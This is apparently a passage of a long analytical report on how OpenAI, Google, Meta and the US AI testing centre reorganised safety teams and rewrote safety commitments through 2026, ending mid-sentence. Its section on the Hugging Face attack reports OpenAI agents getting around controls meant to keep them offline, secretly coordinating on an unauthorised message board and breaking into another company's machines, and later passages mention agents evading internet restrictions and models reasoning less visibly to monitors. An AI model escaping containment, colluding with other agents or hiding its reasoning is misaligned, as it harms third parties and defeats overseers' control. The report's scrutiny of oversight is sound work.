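| Task | Research on controlling AI far more capable than people | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Helping the company keep to its mission | Testing models for catastrophic risks and designing safeguards |
| Leader | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Miles Brundage | Joshua Achiam | Dylan Scandinaro, from February 2026 |
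| Resources | OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power; Fortune reported that the team never got it | No known pledge | No known pledge | No known pledge |
| Reported end | May 2024 | October 2024 | February 2026 | End of July 2026, which OpenAI disputes |
| Where the work went | Some staff moved to similar projects in other teams | Economic research went to the chief economist, some projects to Mission Alignment and the remaining staff to other teams | Unclear; Achiam became "chief futurist" | Senior staff in existing teams, who report to Saachi Jain |

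The size of each team is unclear. The closest figure is from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, who estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety across the company remained in August 2024 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Kokotajlo had quit in April and was a critic of OpenAI, so his count may not be exact, but the article also named eight researchers who had left. A spokesperson said OpenAI was proud of its safety record.

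Kokotajlo did not think anyone had coordinated the departures, and described people "sort of individually giving up". OpenAI did not remove them, but a company can lose experienced safety staff through resignations as easily as through dismissals.

### The promise of computing power

The Superalignment team is the best test of whether OpenAI delivered what it promised, because the promise included a specific figure. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then and gave the team four years to work out how people could control AI systems more capable than all of humanity. Researchers in this field need a lot of computing power because they have to run large models to test ideas on them.

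OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months, until both its leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved it. Jan Leike, one of the leaders, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Fortune later reported that the team never received the share of computing power OpenAI had promised.

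OpenAI has a partial defence, because it had four years to provide the computing power and a slow start would not have broken the promise. But closing the team removed the obvious recipient, and OpenAI would now have to show that other safety researchers received the rest of the computing power.

The pledge was also less generous than it sounded, because it covered a fixed amount of computing power. If OpenAI had 100 units in 2023 and 1,000 a few years later, the promised 20 units would be 2 per cent of the total. Outsiders could have checked the promise only if OpenAI had specified which projects counted and published how much computing power they used.

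### Projects that moved twice

Brundage resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at OpenAI. He thought neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, and he did not expect OpenAI's leaders to find that controversial. He wanted more freedom to publish, and said OpenAI's constraints had become too much.

Brundage wrote in his farewell message that his team's economic researchers would join the chief economist, and that he was working with Achiam to transfer some other projects to Mission Alignment, which Achiam was building. OpenAI was therefore trying to preserve at least part of the team's work.

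OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment after 16 months and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist. Any project that had moved there from AGI Readiness needed a third team by February 2026. By August 2026, Achiam, who would have taken on any such project, had also left the company. A project can lose staff and knowledge at every move, even if each move might look like a transfer on its own.

### The merger of safety and research

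In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one leader. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving after two years in the job. He had been responsible for alignment and for testing models for dangerous abilities. Saachi Jain became his interim replacement. It is unclear whether Heidecke left because of the merger.

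Chen wrote that it was "important that our safety work is integrated with frontier-model development". He wanted safety staff to have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Scott Charney had defended the break-up of Microsoft's central security team in 2014 with a similar argument.

But the merger also created a conflict of interest, because a safety researcher who wants to delay a model now has to persuade an executive responsible for both research and safety. According to TNW, critics argue that this makes the safety team less independent and less able to block a product. The Columbia board had a similar worry about NASA's technical authority.

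Heidecke's departure was part of wider turnover. Business Insider counted 12 executives who left OpenAI in roughly the first eight months of 2026, including people in finance, operations and sales. His exit alone is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI was losing interest in safety.

### The attack on Hugging Face

News of the merger came out on 10 July 2026. The next day, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, began attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code.

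According to OpenAI's technical report, as summarised in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026), the attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, though some press accounts say it went on for months. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on several models to test how well they could hack. The agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then used publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its machines and download four private code repositories.

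METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated the attack with OpenAI's cooperation (METR, 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had set up an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. It told Hugging Face the next day and the public on 21 July.

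The merger almost certainly did not cause the attack, since the merger became public only a day earlier. OpenAI had probably designed the faulty controls under the earlier organisation, which weakens the case for simply restoring it. The merger matters more for what happened afterwards, because the new leaders had to deal with the most serious safety failure OpenAI had disclosed.

### The dispute over Preparedness

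In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI presented the change as streamlining before a stock market listing. Greg Brockman, its president, said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

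On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson denied the report, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" in an update to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for self-improving AI, all reporting to Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

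The two accounts agree on more than the headlines suggest. Both say that senior staff oversee separate subjects, and neither says that OpenAI stopped its safety work. Nobody appears to have lost their job. Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, moved to study the implications of self-improving AI.

People disagree about whether these arrangements still amount to a team. OpenAI put Jain in charge, which partly answers the criticism that nobody was looking at all the risks together. But she also ran the rest of safety, so she had less time for Preparedness than a full-time head would have had. It is also unclear whether the subject leaders share any staff or produce a joint assessment.

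A joint assessment matters because dangerous abilities can combine. A model might be slightly below the danger level for both hacking and working without supervision. Specialists who each assessed only one ability might approve it, while a team that considered both results could worry that the model would hack its way out of a test.

There is also a good argument for splitting up the work. Managers can ignore a central team's warnings, and its members may know less about a model than the people building it. Biological and cybersecurity work also require different skills. If the subject leaders can still warn of dangers and hold back a model, OpenAI may have lost very little by moving them.

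### Pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI slowed down several times after the attack. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) and Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach the "Critical" level for cyber risk |
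| 18 August | Announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| 28 August | Restarted its largest planned training run, which it had put on hold |
| 1 September | Rated Astra "Critical", the first of its models to reach that level for cyber risk |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra, with limits on its hacking abilities |
| Late September | Paused other training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got around internet restrictions |
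| 28 September | Was reported to be shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests |

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed in November that the company had paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards. These decisions slowed OpenAI down while it was competing with Anthropic and preparing to sell shares. OpenAI still made them after it had merged safety with research and split up the Preparedness team's work, which is good evidence that its safety process had some influence on what the company did.

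The decisions are weaker evidence of stop authority, because OpenAI has not said who made them. If safety staff insisted on a pause and management had to accept it, the staff still have stop authority. If Altman decided to pause after hearing their advice, they have only influence, which they could lose when he has other priorities. The "Critical" rating also did not prevent OpenAI from starting a restricted release of Astra two days later.

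OpenAI has since made its process more demanding. A model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has other models try to break out of the test environment. It also requires safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use.

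Reviews at several stages should make it easier to stop a model early. But OpenAI wrote only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its internal advisory group and overseen by the board's safety committee, so it isn't clear which decisions must be reviewed by someone outside the management line.

In late November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that all AI developers agree not to cross certain limits until they could understand and monitor their models better. The limits would use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and other measurements. Altman supported the idea, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development*. Under the proposal, the decision would no longer be up to one company, but competitors would have to agree to it.

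### The dismissal of three safety researchers

David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, resigned in late September 2026. He had helped prepare system cards, which describe a model and its risks. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported the resignation in *OpenAI Safety Head David Robinson Resigns* (2026), citing unnamed media. The headline exaggerates his role. His reasons are not publicly known. OpenAI's future system cards will be better evidence of the effect of his departure than the resignation itself.

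At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings* reports that they worked on monitoring OpenAI's models. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read it for signs of planned misbehaviour, and OpenAI's researchers used it to investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

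The three worried about new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less down. In August, Balesni wrote a proposal that AI companies avoid designs that hide this reasoning. He said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. He also said he had first removed the company's secrets from the proposal.

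On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI started a leak investigation. According to the Wall Street Journal's account, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some had set their messages on Signal, a private messaging app, to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

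The researchers have given these accounts of the reasons:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | He was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation, so talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
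| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

All three deny sharing confidential information outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information. According to The Indian Express (2026), Korbak said nobody put the reasons for his dismissal in writing. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

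OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what they had described, but did not explain what the breach was. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself, which leaves its complaint against her unclear.

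Nobody outside OpenAI can assess an allegation the company will not describe, though it has legitimate reasons to protect its model designs and keep employment matters private. Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outside commentators believed the researchers. Their view mainly reflects how much they trust OpenAI, since they had not seen the evidence either.

Wang had also joined 1,385 other people in signing a petition that asked the US government to slow AI development. She estimated that the signatories made up 8 to 10 per cent of staff at leading AI companies. If many of them worked at OpenAI and kept their jobs, signing it was probably not enough to get someone dismissed. But the three researchers had done more than sign it, and Korbak had pressed OpenAI to give METR more access.

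The dismissals count as a purge, and they may affect other employees in the same way whatever OpenAI's motive was. According to Financial Express, the researchers wrote in their open letter that former colleagues no longer knew which contacts with outside experts OpenAI allowed. The researchers are not neutral witnesses, but an employee who sees a colleague dismissed over contacts with METR has an obvious reason to avoid METR. OpenAI could reduce employees' fear of talking to outside experts by publishing clear rules for such contacts, as Korbak has suggested.

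### The outside assessors

The three researchers were also afraid that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end outside audits. Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
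- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. It also plans to test OpenAI's monitoring systems.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI therefore did not end the audits, and it kept working with METR, the organisation at the centre of Korbak's dismissal. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is assessing. The assessors also get access to some unreleased models, training data and internal records, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

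This is still less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about management would probably not want OpenAI involved.

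OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that the industry had no standards yet for this kind of assessment. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

The publication rules give the assessors some protection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. He welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment.

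OpenAI had already tried a smaller version of this arrangement with METR and Redwood Research. METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings. Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems but, like OpenAI, did not let them see model designs. Anthropic's agreement makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that closer access is impractical.

The programme does not yet count as outside verification, which requires regular checks by a body that the company cannot control or dismiss. OpenAI chose the assessors, agreed the scope of their work, and can decline to renew the arrangement. Apollo's six-person team will stay for only four months. Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's, since its main audience is OpenAI's own staff.

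### Reversion or transfer

OpenAI's record is mixed. If Fortune's report is right, OpenAI did not fully transfer Superalignment's work, because some of the researchers carried on without the resources their team had been promised. AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment mostly stopped being separate teams, and it is hard to tell how much of their work continues. These changes do not show that OpenAI returned to an earlier practice, since a research team can close without anyone dropping a safety check.

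Preparedness looks more like a transfer, because OpenAI kept specialists on each major risk, identified the executive they report to, and applied its "Critical" rating to a major model after the reported break-up. The pauses show OpenAI was willing to act on safety concerns, but they all came within a few months of the attack on Hugging Face, when public attention was intense. The caution may fade, as it did among the drug companies that Haunschild and her colleagues studied.

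Several facts would help to decide between the two explanations:

- Who ordered the pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, and whether safety staff could have forced either decision if management had objected.
- How many people and how much computing power each kind of safety work had before and after the reorganisations.
- Whether the leaders for cyber, biological and other risks can take an objection past Glaese to the board's safety committee, and whether they have ever done so.
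- Which recommendations from safety staff OpenAI rejected, and why.
- What the leak investigation found, preferably as assessed by someone independent of the managers who dismissed the three researchers.

In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. These are allegations, but the lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over internal documents that it would not give to journalists or invited assessors.

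## Safety teams moved or cut at Google, Meta and the US government's AI testing centre

OpenAI's merger in July 2026 put its safety staff under an executive who was also responsible for research. The following month, Google told staff it was moving a safety team in roughly the opposite direction, out of its AI lab and into the division that handles lobbying. Meta hired a group of AI security specialists that summer and let them go by October. The US government's centre for testing AI models got a new name and lost two directors, and its officials began reporting informally to the White House.

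### Google's earlier reorganisations

Google had already reorganised its AI ethics work several times. In 2019 it announced an outside ethics council and dissolved it about a week later, after employees objected to one of its members. Its Ethical AI research team then lost both its leaders within three months. Timnit Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. Google said she had resigned, while she said it had fired her. Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell in February 2021.

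OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* describes another group, the Responsible Innovation team, as Google's main internal watchdog for AI ethics. The team worked in global affairs, the division that includes lobbying and public policy. In early 2024 its leader, Jen Gennai, left the post and Google split the team of about 30 people. A longer article of the same name says about 90 per cent of them moved to trust and safety, which is in the same division and fights abuse of Google's services. Nobody appears to have lost their job. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details, so outsiders could not tell whether the work had been transferred.

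That April, Google moved the Responsible AI teams from its research division to DeepMind, its main AI lab. Google said in *Building for our AI future* that this would bring them closer to "where the models are built and scaled". Less than two and a half years later, Google moved a responsibility team out of DeepMind.

### The move out of DeepMind

In August 2026, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as the lab's chief executive to become chairman, and the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving Google. Fortune (2026) reported that employees in London wondered whether Google was shifting power to its headquarters in California. Hassabis wrote in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that he had "total confidence" in his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu.

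Later that month, Erin Woo reported in the Wall Street Journal that Google was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility team to global affairs. The newspaper had reviewed the internal email announcing the change, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). The team of about 90 people tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on users.

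Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of the work of the Gemini teams, which build Google's main AI models. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but managers turned them down. According to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), employees also worried that the team would be worse at spotting cybersecurity threats in new models.

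Google's argument is stronger for the team's research on how chatbots affect people than for its testing for biological or nuclear risks. The researchers need to know how products use a model and who uses those products, which may be easier to learn in a team that works across the company. The testing depends more on early access to unreleased models. If testers receive a model a week before launch, they have little time to investigate a worrying result, and the launch team will already have planned around the date.

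It is unclear what access the team kept. If it can only test finished models, it has lost part of the access it had at DeepMind, where staff could hear about a new training method from colleagues before anyone asked them to assess it. In another division, they may not know what to ask for. Reorganisations had disrupted these kinds of personal contacts for the AI ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed.

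DeepMind also has an internal review group, the Responsibility and Safety Council, which evaluates its research, projects and collaborations. Before the move, the lab's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and its vice president for responsibility, Helen King, co-chaired it, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. If the council continues and members of the responsibility team still take part, they will have a regular way to challenge decisions inside the lab. If DeepMind's managers now review projects without them, Google will have separated the people who find problems from those who decide how to respond.

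By refusing to let some staff stay, Google kept the specialists together, which avoids the gradual loss that can follow when a company spreads a team across many departments. But people who wanted to work near the models may resign, and Google could then lose much of the team's experience even though it moved every job.

The team was due to move in early September, so there has been little time to see the effects. Google was already working on Gemini 4 when it changed DeepMind's leadership. The safety reports on that model and its successors should give some indication of whether the team still tests for the same risks and has enough time to do so. They will be weaker evidence of the move's effects, because DeepMind changed its chief executive only weeks earlier.

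### Meta's short-lived security group

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, The Information reported. Most of the team joined the group building generative AI products, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. In effect, Meta replaced its central team with staff embedded in other groups, where what they could do depended on their new managers.

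In June 2026 Meta hired the three founders of Virtue AI, an AI security start-up, to help stress-test and improve its safety protocols, according to *Meta poaches top talent from Virtue AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). Other members of the start-up's team joined them. Virtue AI had built tools that automatically search AI systems for weaknesses, and "guardrails" that limit what a system can do while it is running. Its earlier clients included Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government's standards institute.

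The founders joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's advanced AI division. According to People Matters, Bo Li and Dawn Song were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive in the division, while Sanmi Koyejo was to report to Rob Fergus, who ran Meta's long-standing research lab. An internal memo described keeping AI systems safe and reliable as "foundational".

By 2 October Meta was letting the group go. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone told Gold (2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*) that the arrangement "didn't work out as planned" and blamed clashing work styles. He said the division remained focused on AI safety, alignment and the risks of advanced models. He did not explain the clash, which could have been about how cautious Meta should be, or simply about how a small start-up and a very large company run their projects.

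The dismissals count as a purge, but they are poor evidence that Meta reverted to an earlier practice. The group was there for about four months at most and may not have changed any practice in that time. Disbanding a team that nobody listens to can also be better than keeping it.

A ready-made team can start quickly because its members already know how to work together, but the episode shows that they can also leave together. If Bo Li had left alone, her colleagues could have explained the tests she had designed. Meta did not disclose the terms of the arrangement, so it is unclear whether it can keep using Virtue AI's tools. It is also unclear who took over the group's work.

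### The US government's testing centre

The US AI Safety Institute began under President Biden as part of the Commerce Department. Leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. The institute tested some models before release but could not stop their release.

Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US government's AI testing centre the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), with "Super Intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI. Neither new name includes the word "safety", but the names are a poor guide to the centre's work. Staff kept evaluating models after the first renaming, and the main changes of 2026 began before the second.

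In April 2026 a former Anthropic researcher became the centre's director, and within days the White House asked him to resign. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute has since been acting director as well, so the centre has no full-time leader to argue for it.

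The White House also took control of what the centre could announce. In May its officials told the centre to withdraw an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. In June, after Trump signed an executive order on AI, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order. It continued to test models internally.

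Some secrecy is defensible, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computer networks could help criminals or a foreign government, and Anthropic's Mythos had made officials more worried about such attacks. But the halt covered all the centre's reports, including general comparisons of models that contained nothing dangerous. In August, members of Congress started asking why the centre had stopped publishing. It had not resumed by early November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

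Officials ordered the halt deliberately, but they did so in private and tied it to a temporary process, so it is not clearly either decay or a formal reversal. The Los Angeles police weakened their complaints rule in a similarly quiet way in 2002. The government has also kept other parts of the process from the public. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not released it by September.

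### Moving closer to the White House

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official said the move was due to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the centre with him.

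Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the centre would change or tone down its findings because of political appointees or deference to the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research organisation, thought the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that required secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

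Supporters of the move argue that it could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. The influence would be useful because the centre cannot block a release by itself, and a warning about a dangerous model may achieve little if it has to pass through several offices before reaching anyone who can act. Some administration officials had already complained that the June executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was doing. Officials with regular access to Kratsios might have prevented that duplication.

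The argument about money is more doubtful. The centre received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years and about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Kratsios told a House committee in July that the centre needed more resources, partly because private companies pay testing experts far more than the government does, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He therefore already supported giving it more resources before the planned move.

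Congress would have to provide the money, and some members are willing. The House science committee unanimously approved a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year. Obernolte thought it needed closer to $100 million and proposed that amount, but he withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew exactly what the centre would require. Lawmakers may be less willing to fund a testing centre whose findings they cannot see.

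OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has also lobbied for a stronger centre. The company may value competent outside testing. It may also prefer a civilian centre it knows to security agencies that could be slower to approve its models. Its support is therefore weak evidence about how demanding the tests are.

### Reporting lines and independence

A safety team's access to models depends more on its right to see them than on its place in the organisation chart. CAISI is not part of any AI company, yet its staff tested unreleased models because the companies agreed to it. Google could give its responsibility team similar access while the team sits in global affairs, by promising it every major model a fixed time before release and the computing power to test it. If the promise were in writing, the team could also show when someone had broken it. But such rights help only if people use them,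 and NASA did not always use its right to see Boeing's simulator data.

Independence is harder to judge because every manager has some interest in the result. At DeepMind, Google's testers worked for the lab that had to release the models. In global affairs they are further from the pressure to release, which is part of what the Columbia board wanted for NASA's engineers. But global affairs also lobbies on AI laws. If it is telling a government that Gemini needs no further regulation, a finding that Gemini could help someone build a weapon would be awkward for it. The team probably now faces less pressure over launch dates and more over how Google looks to governments.

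CAISSI was already poorly protected from political pressure when it answered only to the Commerce Department. The White House forced out its director and stopped its public reports months before The Information reported the plan to move its officials. Much of the loss of independence had happened by June, but someone comparing organisation charts would have dated it to the autumn.

A halt in publication is the easiest of these changes for outsiders to notice, and probably the most damaging for CAISI. A safety team inside a company can sometimes persuade managers in private, but a government centre that cannot stop a release relies heavily on other people reading its findings. If it published them, customers could compare models, researchers could check its methods, and a company with a bad result would have to explain it. Obernolte's bill would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would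 protect these uses only if it also required the centre to publish.

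## Written safety commitments that AI companies later changed

Google and Meta reorganised their safety staff. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also rewritten the rules that safety staff apply. These rewrites are at least partly formal reversals, and they are easier to study than decay because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

### Google's list of forbidden uses

Google published a set of AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of its employees had protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". Google said at the time that it would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

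On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list. In its new principles, it promises "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence, in line with international law and human rights. An employee who objects to a project now has to argue that the oversight is not appropriate, which is much harder to settle than the old question of whether the project was a weapon.

Google's leaders removed the prohibition on weapons themselves and announced the change the same day. The 2018 principles said Google would adapt its approach as it learned, but they set out no procedure for dropping a prohibition. Executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika explained the decision by pointing to global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead its development. Human Rights Watch replied that the reversal showed why voluntary principles cannot replace law. The change removed Google's clearest basis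 for refusing to build weapons, though it does not establish that Google went on to build them.

### OpenAI's exception for a reckless rival

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if safeguards had reduced its risk to "medium" or lower. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), uses two capability thresholds instead. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, meaning it could cause severe harm in a new way, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

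The second version also added an exception that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not rise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI promised to confirm that the other company had done this, announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards stronger than that company's.

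If a rival released an unfiltered model that helps beginners make a known biological weapon, filters on OpenAI's equivalent model would stop few attackers, because they could use the rival's. That is a reasonable case for some flexibility. But OpenAI would itself assess whether overall risk had risen, and if it had removed its own filters, attackers could still use its model after the rival fixed the first one.

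OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend safeguards for particular models and changes to the Preparedness Framework, but it only advises management. Outsiders learned about the exception when OpenAI published the new version with a change log. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version "clearly better" but said it "isn't much of a commitment", because it did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

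On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that stronger safeguards had become more urgent because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that the company's Astra model might reach the Critical level for hacking. The company had also made a new form of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. The monitoring needs about 20 per cent more computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

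The timing was still awkward, because OpenAI was rewriting its rule just as a model approached the level at which the rule required it to stop work. The existing text lets OpenAI resume once it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself defines. The things to check in the next version are whether it keeps the halt and whether anyone outside management must agree before the halt ends.

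### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The first version (Anthropic, 2023) set out AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. More capable models needed stricter security and limits on their use. Anthropic would test a model for dangerous abilities each time its effective computing power grew fourfold, and also every three months. It pledged to stop training a model that came close to the next level before the required security was ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described this pledge as perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

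Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund called it the policy's most significant update yet. The table compares the policy's first version with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must stop | It will "pause the scaling" or delay release whenever its safety measures are not ready | It will delay a highly capable model if it has a significant lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker |
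| Dangerous models from rivals | They do not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose a catastrophic risk | Anthropic can use them to help justify going ahead, if the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve |
| Future safeguards | Anthropic will define the next level's tests before it trains a model at the current level | Anthropic publishes goals, which are "not hard commitments", and grades its progress |
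| Reports | Quarterly internal reports on how it is carrying out the policy | Public risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |
| Changing the policy | The board approves after consulting the Trust | The same |

The new policy does not require a delay if Anthropic is level with a rival that takes few precautions. That is when keeping the old pledge would have hurt the company most. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not arisen but "looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it".

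The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that chooses some of the company's directors. The board must consult the Trust before changing the policy, but the Trust cannot veto the change. Version 3.0 of the policy does require the Trust's approval when a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous too. The board could remove that requirement after consulting the Trust, even if the Trust objected.

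Anthropic must publish a new version of its safety policy no later than the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give the public advance notice. In February, the announcement and the new rules had the same date. Anthropic's policy page includes the old versions and marked-up comparisons for several of them, but it lists no comparison for version 3.0.

The company had already loosened smaller parts of the policy:

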